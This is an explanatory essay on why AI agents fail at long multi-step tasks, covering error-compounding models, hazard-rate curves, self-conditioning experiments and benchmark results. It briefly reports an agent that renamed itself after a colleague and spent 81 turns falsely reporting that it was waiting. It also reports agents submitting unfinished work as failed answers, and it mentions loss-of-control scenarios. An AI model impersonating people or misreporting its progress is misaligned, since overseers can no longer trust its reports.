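# Long-horizon task performance in AI systems: why sustained work may be harder than short tasks

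## What makes a task long, and what coherence adds

Long-horizon task performance is an AI system's ability to finish work that takes many steps, where later steps depend on earlier ones. A current model that answers short exam questions almost perfectly may still abandon a software project halfway, or deliver a finished program that does not run. Researchers disagree about how much of that gap is a real weakness and how much comes from small risks of error adding up.

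### The parts of an agent

Each of these systems is built on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. The model processes text in tokens, which are usually a little shorter than a word, and its context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. Developers train the model in two main stages. In pretraining, they adjust it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the results, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely.

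An agent is a language model that acts repeatedly through tools. It issues a command, such as one to open a file or run a test, receives the result and chooses its next action. Each action is a step, and the full record of actions and results in one attempt is a trajectory. The harness is the software around the model, which carries out the commands, selects what goes into the context window and supplies memory, checks and restarts. In *LongHorizon-Harness*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept the same model and changed only the harness, and the share of tasks passed on one set of computer-use tests rose from 51.8% to 80.7%. A score on long tasks therefore measures the model and harness together.

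A company might want to move its billing program, about 60,000 lines of code in several hundred files, to another programming language. The job would take a skilled engineer several weeks. An agent doing it would have to read the old program, choose a structure for the new one, translate the files, run tests, fix what breaks and switch the company over. On the first day it would have to decide, for instance, whether to store money as whole cents or as decimal fractions, and hundreds of later files would depend on that decision.

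### Five things people call "long"

A task can be long in several senses. It can take many steps, many tokens, a lot of clock time or a lot of human time (the time a skilled person would need), or there can be a long delay before anyone finds out whether the work succeeded. The migration is long in all of these senses, but a task can easily be long in one and short in another.

A run can take many steps because it is going badly, even when the task is short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was, copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The log shows 98 actions over 22 minutes, only two of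 which changed anything outside the agent.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) defines a task's intrinsic length as the fewest effective actions an ideal agent would need, so actions wasted on repeated failure don't count. Counting the steps agents actually took can give odd results. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a test of agents on realistic software tools, sorted its tasks into thirds by average number of turns, and two of the leading models, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and GPT-5, scored higher on the longest third than on the middle one. This may be because agents gave up early on some hard tasks, which made those tasks look short.

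Answering a single question about a thousand-page contract takes one step but several hundred thousand tokens. Conversely, *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that a harness can run a task of many steps within a short context window if it keeps summarising or discarding what came before. The survey treats horizon as a property of the task, context length as a property of the model and memory as a property of the whole system, and it fairly criticises the literature for mixing them up.

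A task can take a long time but involve little work. An agent that monitors another model's training, for example, may check a few numbers every hour for a week. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update on the company's own use of agents, reports that they succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks in writing the code that runs finished models. This is only weak evidence that waiting isn't what makes a task hard, because OpenAI did not sort the tasks by clock time and the two kinds of work differ in many other ways.

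A task that takes a person a long time may take an AI agent little time and few actions. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a 50% time horizon for each model it tests, which is how long people take on tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions and often write in one go what a person would build up by trial and revision. METR therefore rejects the common reading of the time horizon as the time an agent can work alone.

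Long tasks can also delay feedback. Choosing a research direction may take an afternoon, but learning whether it was a good choice may take a year, whereas an agent working through a thousand small programming exercises can learn the result of each within seconds. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, links this difference to training: reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm.

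### Coherence

A task could be long in several of these ways and still be easy to divide. METR gives the example of a thousand separate mathematics problems that take one hour each. It counts them as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one without talking to the others. Its example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

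An error can do more damage when later steps depend on it. Suppose an agent solves a thousand unrelated problems, getting each right 99% of the time. On average, 990 answers are right, and the customer can use all of them. If the task is instead a thousand dependent steps with the same accuracy, where errors are independent and any one ruins the result, the chance of a sound result is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. A perfect score on the unrelated problems is just as unlikely, but the customer doesn't need one. Real dependent work is less rigid than this, because errors can be repaired or can lead to more errors. An agent that stored money wrongly in one file may notice and fix it a week later, or it may write fifty more files that rely on the mistake.

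Coherence means that later actions remain consistent with the goal, with earlier decisions and with the true state of the work. An agent in the billing migration could lose it by redesigning the invoices when the company had asked for identical behaviour. It could also use decimal fractions in the 240th file after settling on whole cents in the third, or record the tax calculations as finished when no test of them had run. Ma and colleagues argue that long work is difficult because the agent must sustain coherent progress, not because of any individual step. They write that an agent has to keep track of the requirements, the actions already completed, the things produced so far and the facts discovered.

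The definition includes the "true state" because an agent can act consistently on a wrong picture of its situation. Chen and colleagues define coherence as consistency with one evolving picture of the goal and the plan. The agent that waited for Alex Turner arguably met that standard for 81 turns, since waiting is sensible after asking a colleague a question. But its picture was wrong, because Turner had never received the question.

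Something similar may explain a result in *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested five language models on 1,050 business tasks in which later activities depend on earlier outputs, ranging from about 64,000 to a million tokens of work. On the larger tasks, the agents more often submitted failed answers when much of the work was undone and they still had tool calls left. It is unclear from this result whether they had lost track of what remained or misjudged when to stop.

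### Grading ability by duration

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo made an early attempt to put task length at the centre of the discussion. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work, and Ngo proposed treating it as a scale instead of a threshold. A "t-AGI" is a system that, on most cognitive tasks, beats most human experts who have time t to do them, with the time limit applying only to the humans.

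A one-second AGI recognises objects and ungrammatical sentences. A one-minute AGI answers questions about a short passage, a one-hour AGI handles problem sets and short articles, and a one-day AGI develops new apps or reviews scientific papers. A one-month AGI would carry out medium-term plans coherently, such as founding a start-up. Ngo expected a one-year AGI to beat humans at "basically everything", because he thought longer projects almost always break down into parts that can be done without a view of the whole. He judged that the systems of 2023 had reached the one-second level and were close to the one-minute level, and predicted that at the end of 2025 the best humans would still be better at robustly pursuing a plan over several days.

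A commenter on the post objected that it matters what the person does with the month. Summarising a 10,000-page book and working out the design principles of a new kind of laser sensor both take a person about that long, but only the sensor requires concepts that nobody has written down. Ngo conceded that AI would not become able to do all one-month tasks at once, but maintained that it would do so closer together than people would otherwise expect. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI rises unevenly with the time a task takes a human, barely increasing between 2 and 30 minutes and then climbing steadily.

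### Four explanations of the gap

A model that can translate any single file of the billing program might still fail to deliver the whole program. There are four possible explanations, and more than one may be true.

The simplest explanation is that long tasks contain more steps, and the agent has a small, constant chance of a fatal error at each one. If that is all, the agent should handle the 300th file as well as the third, its chance of success should fall by the same factor with each additional hundred files, and a modest cut in the error rate should let it complete much longer tasks. Chen and colleagues call this a useful null model but doubt that it describes real agents. They cite Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business in which capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop from which it rarely recovered. This evidence is weaker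 than it looks, because a constant chance of derailing would also produce some good runs and some ruined ones.

Accuracy may instead fall during the task. An agent's own earlier mistakes might mislead it, or the accumulated text might make the relevant parts harder to find, which Ma and colleagues call context rot. If so, the agent should do worse on a file in the third week than on an equally difficult file on the first day. Handing the work to a fresh copy of the model, with a short and accurate summary of its current state, should restore the lost accuracy.

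Long tasks may instead require skills that short ones don't. In *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, Steve Newman compares two projects he helped to lead. Three people built the first version of what became Google Docs in about four months, keeping the whole system in their heads and fixing problems as they arose. A later system for analysing log data took roughly 100 person-years, and Newman had to spot patterns across many failures and plan changes over several years. He names three abilities that large projects stress: picking out the relevant details from a great many, learning how a particular project works, and monitoring one's own progress. He rejects the idea, which Ngo's one-year rung depends on, that big projects split cleanly into smaller ones. If he is right, an agent could translate every file correctly and still fail the migration, and two models with equal scores on short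 tasks could differ widely on long ones. Newman's evidence is his experience with human teams, so AI systems might not need the same abilities.

Long tasks may instead be harder because of how models are trained. Ngo argued that the longer an episode runs, the further the model gets from anything it was trained on, and that training on long tasks takes more computing power and more real time, so developers can gather less data. If so, models should succeed less often on tasks longer than those they trained on, and improve when developers add longer tasks to the training. The number of long tasks needed is in dispute. One commenter on Ngo's post expected that training mostly on short tasks, plus a little on longer ones, would be enough.

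A lack of training could cause accuracy to fall or skills to be absent, so evidence for it does not count against either as an explanation of failure on long tasks. The chance of at least one error grows with the number of steps, so anyone who claims a separate weakness at long tasks has to show more failures than the error rate per step already implies.

### Why the answer matters

Businesses care how long a task agents can complete because, as Ma and colleagues put it, this increasingly determines how much work people can delegate. But a long time horizon is not enough to make delegation worthwhile. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) warns that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, and that an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will require more human labour. At OpenAI, agents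 completed an estimated 46% of research tasks of two to four human hours in October 2026, and 35% of those of four to eight hours. Both figures had risen considerably since March, but they were still too low for a company to leave its billing program to an agent unsupervised for a month.

Forecasts depend even more heavily on the answer. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* notes with some alarm that METR's time horizon was the main input to the timelines forecast of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. METR's note adds that in the AI Futures Project's timelines model, changing one assumption about how horizons will grow can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. If arithmetic explains the gap, each doubling of task length requires only a lower error rate, but if large projects require skills of their own, progress on day-long tasks is weaker evidence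 about year-long ones. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from company data that forecasts built on such benchmarks already overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can do.

The same question matters for risk assessments. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes its evaluation of GPT-5 as assessing whether that model, or models soon to follow, posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. In many such scenarios, an AI system pursues a plan for weeks against human resistance, which takes at least as much coherence as moving a billing program. A real weakness at sustained work would make those scenarios less likely for as long as it lasted. But if models fail at long tasks only because the chance of an error accumulates over many steps, a small gain in accuracy could remove the weakness.

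## How small error rates add up over many steps

Suppose an agent moving the billing program gets each step right with probability p, and a single error ruins the job. Suppose also that errors are independent, meaning that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at the next. The agent then gets through two steps with probability p × p, and through n steps with probability p^n.

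If an agent gets each step right with probability p and completes n steps with probability p^n, then the longest task it can finish with probability s has n = ln(s)/ln(p) steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula for horizon length. With s at 50%, an agent that is right 99% of the time has a horizon of about 69 steps. At 99.9% the horizon is about 693 steps, and at 99.99% about 6,931. When errors are rare, the 50% horizon is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so an agent that makes half as many errors can do tasks about twice as long. The horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is higher. The agent with a 693-step horizon can manage only about 10 steps if it has to succeed 99% of the time.

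A test of single steps would barely separate an agent that scores 99% from one that scores 99.9%. On a job of 500 steps, the first agent would succeed 0.7% of the time and the second 61%. Sinha and colleagues calculate the accuracy an agent needs to keep doubling its horizon, the length of task it can complete. Going from 64 steps to 128 requires raising accuracy from 98.9% to 99.5%, and doubling again to 256 requires only 99.7%. Scores on short tests can therefore seem to level off while an agent's horizon grows exponentially.

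Although these gains are small in percentage points, each doubling requires developers to remove half of the remaining errors. The formula does not imply that the next half will be as easy to remove as the last.

### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the same formula in March 2023 to argue that current language models are "doomed". These models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time and choose each based on the tokens before it. LeCun assumed that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which falls exponentially towards zero as n grows. He wrote that training can make e smaller but cannot eliminate the problem, and that the solution would be a fluent model that isn't autoregressive. He made the same claim at a New York University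 seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is correct, so the dispute is about whether it describes real systems. If e were 1%, half of all answers would have gone wrong after about 70 tokens; at 0.1%, this would take about 700 tokens. Models now write working programs much longer than that, so either e is very small or most bad tokens do no lasting harm.

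Sinha and colleagues tested models on the easy task of looking up numbers in a list and adding them all together. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 numbers and still get the total right at least 80% of the time, which suggests, under the formula, an error rate of about one in 10,000 additions. Real work is less uniform than adding numbers, so this result is weak evidence about the error rate in a billing migration.

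LeCun's argument assumes that errors are independent. He called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025). But dependence between errors can make long tasks easier. If each of two steps goes wrong 10% of the time, 81% of attempts are error-free when the errors are independent, compared with 90% when they always occur together, because the errors are concentrated in fewer attempts. An agent does worse than p^n only if its later steps are less reliable even when every earlier step went well.

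*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models' results with the formula's predictions over 23,392 attempts. Qwen3 30B passed 75.8% of short tasks. The long tasks were about four times as long, so the formula predicts a pass rate of 0.758^4, or 33%, but the model passed only 22.2%. The paper attributes the gap to an agent's tendency to persist in an error once it has made one. That can't be a sufficient explanation by itself, because the formula already counts a task as failed once any part of it fails. The long tasks may have had harder parts, or the model may have made early errors that would not have made a short task fail.

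The averages in the same paper, however, don't fit a fixed error rate. The ten models passed 76.3% of short tasks on average, from which the formula predicts a pass rate of roughly 34% on long tasks. They passed 50.5% of the long tasks and 52.1% of the very long ones. With a fixed error rate, the pass rate would have kept falling as the tasks got longer, at least if the tasks differed only in length.

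LeCun also assumes that a model never recovers from an error. In the discussion under *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a commenter objected that a model reasoning in writing can notice and correct a wrong answer it has written down. Miranda suggests treating the model as either on track or off track, with some chance of getting back on track after an error. If an agent goes off track at 1% of steps and has a 10% chance of returning at each step after that, its chance of being on track levels off at about 91%, however long the job lasts. Without recovery, its chance of still being on track after 500 steps would be under 1%. Miranda proposes testing which version fits real systems better but reports no results.

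Some errors can't be reversed, such as deleting the only copy of the customer records. If one error in twenty is of this kind, success again declines exponentially with the number of steps, but the agent in the example has a 50% horizon of about 1,500 steps instead of 69. So p^n is still a reasonable formula if p is the chance of avoiding a fatal error, meaning one that nobody repairs. LeCun's conclusion doesn't follow, though, because the chance of a fatal error may be low enough for any task people care about, even if it never reaches zero.

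### Ord's half-life

It is often unclear what counts as a step in real work. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord avoided this problem by measuring a task's length as the time a human would need to do it. He took his method from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next unit of length given no failure so far.

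Ord hypothesized that an agent's hazard rate is constant for every minute a task would take a human. If T is the agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of success on a task of length t is then 0.5^(t/T). Radioactive atoms decay by the same rule, so Ord described the 50% horizon as the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of one eight-hour working day has a 50% chance of completing one day's work and a 25% chance of completing two days' work. This would explain why an agent can't do a sixteen-hour task as reliably as an eight-hour one by splitting it in two. Dividing up the work doesn't change the chance of success, so an hour-long task is as hard as six ten-minute tasks that must all succeed.

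The hypothesis predicts that the horizon for success rate p is ln(p)/ln(q) times the horizon for success rate q. An agent's 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of its 50% horizon, its 90% horizon about a seventh, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR had found that 50% horizons double every seven months. Ord calculated that, at that pace, 99% horizons would reach any given length about four years after 50% horizons did.

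Ord tested the constant-hazard hypothesis on METR's results from 170 tasks, mostly in software and reasoning, each labelled with the time a person needs. METR had fitted an S-shaped curve with two adjustable parameters to each agent's results. Ord drew exponential curves, which have only one, over METR's charts for six agents. He judged by eye that they fitted about as well overall, and asked for a proper statistical test. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes. Ord considered this ratio of 0.25 close enough to the predicted 0.32, given the noise. However, METR's own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), describes 80% horizons as roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant hazard predicts about three times.

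Human performance did not fit the constant-hazard hypothesis well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would predict 6% success at twelve hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. Ord thought people might be better at correcting failed parts of a task. He also noted that the chart combined people of different ability, which would make the curve fall more slowly even if each person had a constant hazard.

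### Hamilton's falling hazard

Hamilton (2026) replaced Ord's exponential with a Weibull curve, which survival analysts use when a hazard may change over time. The chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^((t/T)^k), where T is the 50% horizon. If k is 1, the hazard is constant, as in Ord's model. If k is above 1, the hazard rises as the task goes on, as it does for a machine part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard falls.

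Hamilton found k below 1 for every model in METR's data and for people, with people at about 0.37 and the leading models between 0.6 and 0.9. Newer models had lower hazards overall, but he found no sign that k was moving towards the human value. He warned that he was estimating two related parameters from limited data, especially for weak models that fail almost at once.

This persuaded Ord to withdraw his hypothesis. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, dated 4 February 2026, he writes that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". He was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have convinced him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He gives the typical value of k for AI as about 0.6, the bottom of Hamilton's range for leading models.

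The difference is easiest to see when every curve has the same 50% horizon, T. The last row shows the S-shaped log-logistic curve that METR fits, 1/(1 + (t/T)^b), with the slope b set to 1.

| Curve | Success at length T/4 | Success at length 4T | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 84% | 6% | T/69 |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 (AI) | 74% | 20% | about T/1,200 |
| Weibull, k = 0.37 (people) | 66% | 31% | about T/93,000 |
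| Log-logistic, slope 1 | 80% | 20% | T/99 |

For a given 50% horizon, a lower k means more success on longer tasks and less on shorter ones. If an agent's 50% horizon is one hour, its 99% horizon is 52 seconds under a constant hazard but about 3 seconds with k = 0.6. The retraction is therefore bad news for a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised, even though a falling hazard sounds encouraging.

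I would be foolish to take the bottom of these curves literally, though.

With k at 0.37 and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, people's 99% horizon, the task length at which they succeed 99% of the time, would be about 0.06 seconds. The fitted curves describe the middle of the data, where success rates run from about 20% to 80%, and the 99% horizon is far outside that range.

Hamilton compared the Weibull and log-logistic curves and found that each fitted better for seven models, with the log-logistic slightly ahead overall. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tested several curves by predicting an agent's results on one family of tasks from its results on the others. The Weibull and most versions of the log-logistic did about equally well, and a log-logistic with one slope shared by all models did best.

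According to Ord, the 99% horizon under the log-logistic curve is about 20 times the one under the Weibull. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell the curves apart where failures are very rare. METR has about 230, so any 99% horizon quoted for a current agent depends mostly on which curve was chosen. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

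### Easy tasks and hopeless ones

Hamilton took the falling hazard to mean that models "get better over time" as they work. METR's data can't show this, because they record whether an agent passed or failed on many different tasks, some short and some long, but don't follow it through a task.

Suppose an agent is well suited to half of all tasks and poorly suited to the rest. Its half-life is ten hours on the good half and fifteen minutes on the bad half, and its hazard is constant within each task. On one-hour tasks, it succeeds 93% of the time in the good half and 6% in the bad half, an average of about 50%. On four-hour tasks, it succeeds 76% of the time in the good half and almost never in the bad half, an average of 38%. A single constant hazard that gave 50% at one hour would give only 6% at four hours. The combined curve therefore has a falling hazard, although the agent never becomes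 more reliable during any task. The hazard falls because almost all the successes on longer tasks come from the good half, so the curve increasingly reflects the agent's lower hazard on those tasks.

Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any Weibull curve with k of 1 or less, and any log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less, could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard. The hazard within each task could even be rising. Under Zhao's assumptions, the k fitted to the whole set of tasks is only a lower limit on the k within a task, so Hamilton's k of 0.6 is compatible with agents that get worse as they work.

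There is good evidence that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. Zhao cites a count by Nguyen and Fithian in which an agent's repeated attempts at a METR task all had the same result in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon is about 21 minutes for tasks of typical difficulty, but under a minute for tasks picked at random. In the comments, METR researchers disputed the size of that gap, partly because many of the human times are rough estimates.

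Repeated attempts can also show whether the hazard changes during a task. Under a constant hazard, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. The two-hour task is harder if the hazard rises during a task, because its second hour is riskier than its first, and easier if the hazard falls. In the example above, both chances are 44%, as expected under a constant hazard.

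Zhao made this comparison with METR's data and found no clear sign of a falling hazard in any model. For five leading models in METR's older results, the comparison suggested a rising hazard. In the newer results, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The method assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a one-hour task resembles the first hour of a longer one. The data can't confirm either assumption, and Zhao warns that an apparent rise might only mean that human time is a loose measure of difficulty. Even with these limits, the results are enough to show that Ord's new title is too confident.

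Records of individual attempts don't settle whether the error rate stays constant either. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the fault that caused the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through. If the chance of such a fault were small and the same at every step, it would typically occur near the middle, so the result suggests that the chance falls as a run goes on. But they looked for the earliest fault in each run, and failed runs often drag on, as with the agent that spent 81 turns waiting for Alex Turner, which makes any fault look early as a share of the run.

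*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports instead that the failure rate per step accelerates over the course of a task, based on tests of agents making business decisions. Its figures are hard to reconcile, because it gives an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success after eight steps, whereas 0.61^8 is about 2%.

### Hilton's alternative

These models treat a long task as a series of chances to fail. Jacob Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, suggests that a long task may be hard mainly because it is more likely to contain one very hard part. Translating 300 billing files might be easy except for one file of tax rules that is hard to understand. Success then depends on whether the agent can handle that file, and making fewer slips on the other 299 won't help if it can't.

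Hilton's model treats each task as a contest between the agent and the task. Each side gets a set of random values. The number of values is proportional to length for the task and represents ability for the agent. The agent succeeds if its highest value beats the task's highest value. Suppose the agent has m values and the task has n. The highest of all m + n values is equally likely to be any of them, so the agent succeeds with probability m/(m + n). This is the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians use to rate chess players. The model uses task length as the opponent's rating and doesn't require the agent to get through a series of steps without failing.

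As a function of task length, the formula is a log-logistic curve with a slope of 1, which explains why METR's S-shaped curve should fit and fixes one of its two parameters in advance. In METR's results, Hilton found slopes between 0.71 and 1.13 for AI models, mostly a little below 1. Errors in measuring human time would flatten the slope in this way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a slope of 1.01, and its 80% horizon was about a quarter of its 50% horizon, as expected for a slope of 1. People had a slope of 0.56, which is harder to explain with this model. METR's later finding that a single shared slope predicts best also fits Hilton's account, although METR did not try a Weibull curve with a shared k.

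Hilton accepts that his model ignores failures on the easier parts of a task, just as Ord's ignores recovery from small errors. Ord replied that a more natural model would have the agent face every part in turn, with some parts harder than others. Ord's model would then be the case where all parts are equally hard, and something like Hilton's would be the case where one part is much harder than the rest.

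The success curve alone isn't enough to distinguish the two accounts. Zhao proved that when each task has a constant hazard but the hazard varies between tasks, the result can be exactly the curve that Hilton derives from a single hardest part. To tell the accounts apart, researchers need experiments that lengthen the same task while keeping its steps equally hard, and that record where the errors occur.

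## Whether mistakes lead to more mistakes

In one such experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave a model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. Because the model was given both the numbers and the order in which to look them up, the task tested only execution, the ability to carry out steps already chosen. Every turn required the same lookup and addition, but later turns had much more text before them.

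Task accuracy is the share of runs that contain no mistake so far. Turn accuracy is how often the model correctly adds the new number to the total it last reported, even if that total was already wrong. Old errors that remain in the total therefore don't lower turn accuracy. If a model makes one mistake and then adds every later number correctly, it has failed the task, but its turn accuracy after the mistake is perfect.

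The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, had between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. If the error rate were constant, it would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that drop, which is hard to reconcile with a near-perfect first turn. Turn accuracy declined as the runs went on.

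Models' accuracy stayed nearly perfect over long runs when they did only half of the step, either looking up numbers or adding pairs of numbers. It declined slowly when they had to add given numbers to a running total, and much faster when they also had to look up the numbers.

### Errors in the model's own history

Turn accuracy could fall because the text gets longer or because it contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones and chose how many were wrong. If all 99 earlier answers were correct, any drop in accuracy at turn 100 must come from length. They then kept the length the same and raised the share of wrong answers.

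Both causes lowered accuracy. It was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 even with a perfect history, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers in that history rose. Sinha and colleagues call the second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model makes more errors when its own earlier errors are in its context.

Larger models stayed accurate over more turns. When the history contained no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were still nearly perfect at turn 100. But they still self-conditioned, making more mistakes when the history contained their own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suspect that pretraining on text prediction causes this. After a page of wrong sums, the most likely continuation may be another wrong sum, and larger models are better at picking up such patterns. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

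Thinking models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write out reasoning before they answer, were the exception. The thinking versions of Qwen3 were as accurate at turn 100 after a completely wrong history as after a correct one. Their training may have weakened the tendency to continue a pattern. Another possible reason is that the harness deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked through each turn afresh. Sinha and colleagues read the reasoning and found that it did not refer back to earlier answers.

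Simpler remedies were more limited. Gemma3 models prompted to reason step by step, without special training, were still more likely to make mistakes after earlier ones. Telling models to recheck their total at every turn helped Gemma3 until the extra text used up its context window, while the Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the check itself. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked well, but only because each turn required just the latest total. Real projects usually need more of their history.

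In the single-reply version of the task, GPT-5 managed 2,176 numbers, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 could not get beyond six. Developers have since replaced all of these models, but the 2025 results still show that models that looked similar on short tests could differ by a factor of five or more on a longer task.

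### Newer models and more realistic work

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) describes a similar test built from a 400-step ledger. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, had to number each record, process it and say whether its code had appeared before. When its past answers were left unaltered, the model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one past answer so that the count was too high by ten. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When a reminder of the true count preceded every message, the model returned to the right number within two steps.

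This is a different failure from self-conditioning. A model that counts 110, 111, 112 when it should be at 100, 101, 102 is carrying an earlier error forward but making no new ones, so its turn accuracy would be perfect. The earlier error can still ruin a job, but it is easier to fix, because one correct statement of the present state may be enough. But in a harder version of Serval's ledger, where irrelevant text before each message had made the count wrong, a single reminder had no visible effect in 5 of 15 runs.

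Serval also found that the model became worse at recognising repeated codes after step 200, even at steps with no earlier error of any kind. Self-conditioning can't explain that decline. But the evidence is only five late errors on each of two machines, and some of the late questions were harder because the repeated code was further back.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) comes closer to confirming Sinha and colleagues, since it reports that an error at one step of a state-tracking task raises the chance of an error at the next. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) offers contrary evidence, describing a model working through MD5, a standard procedure for computing a file's digital fingerprint, in 196 dependent tool calls. An agent with a 1% chance of error per call would complete all 196 without a mistake only 14% of the time. Serval notes that the model did lose count of the rounds,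 which it had to track implicitly, whereas the ledger model wrote down its count at every step.

The evidence from realistic tasks is harder to interpret. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs and judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. They warn that such judgements are subjective. A more basic problem is that an agent that repeats a mistake because the task is too hard looks just like one that repeats a mistake because it has seen itself make it.

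In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, problems specific to long work caused between 52% (GPT-5.4) and 69% (Kimi-K2.6) of incorrect turns. The largest group was cascades, in which a wrong intermediate result spoils later analyses. Most of these seem to be inherited errors. If an agent drops the wrong customers from a table, the averages it later calculates from that table will be wrong even if its arithmetic is correct.

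The clearest case of imitation comes from very small models. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters just after a tool call had failed and returned an error message. All six became more likely to make the same call again. They repeated it word for word in 19% of cases, compared with none before they had seen it fail. Most of the effect came from having the call's wording in the context. The result shows that the mechanism exists, but it doesn't show that it still matters much in current frontier models, which are vastly larger.

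Thinking also does less to stop mistakes from causing more mistakes than the Qwen3 result suggests. That result concerns errors in earlier turns, and the harness had removed the reasoning from those turns. Within one long stretch of reasoning, *FoE* (2026) finds that models reuse wrong intermediate results and build further errors on them, and that their later "corrections" often change the wording but keep the mistake. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) finds that thinking models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on tasks where step-by-step calculation helps, but less often on LogiQA2, a logic test that depends more on recognising patterns.

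Sinha and colleagues provide convincing evidence that seeing past errors makes models more likely to err when they answer without thinking. For today's agents, the evidence for this effect is weaker than the evidence that errors spread because later work builds on earlier mistakes.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The distinction between execution and reasoning arose partly from a dispute over the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked thinking models to write out full solutions to this and three other puzzles. The models did well on small puzzles but failed completely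 beyond a certain size, which the researchers took as a sign of limits in the models' reasoning.

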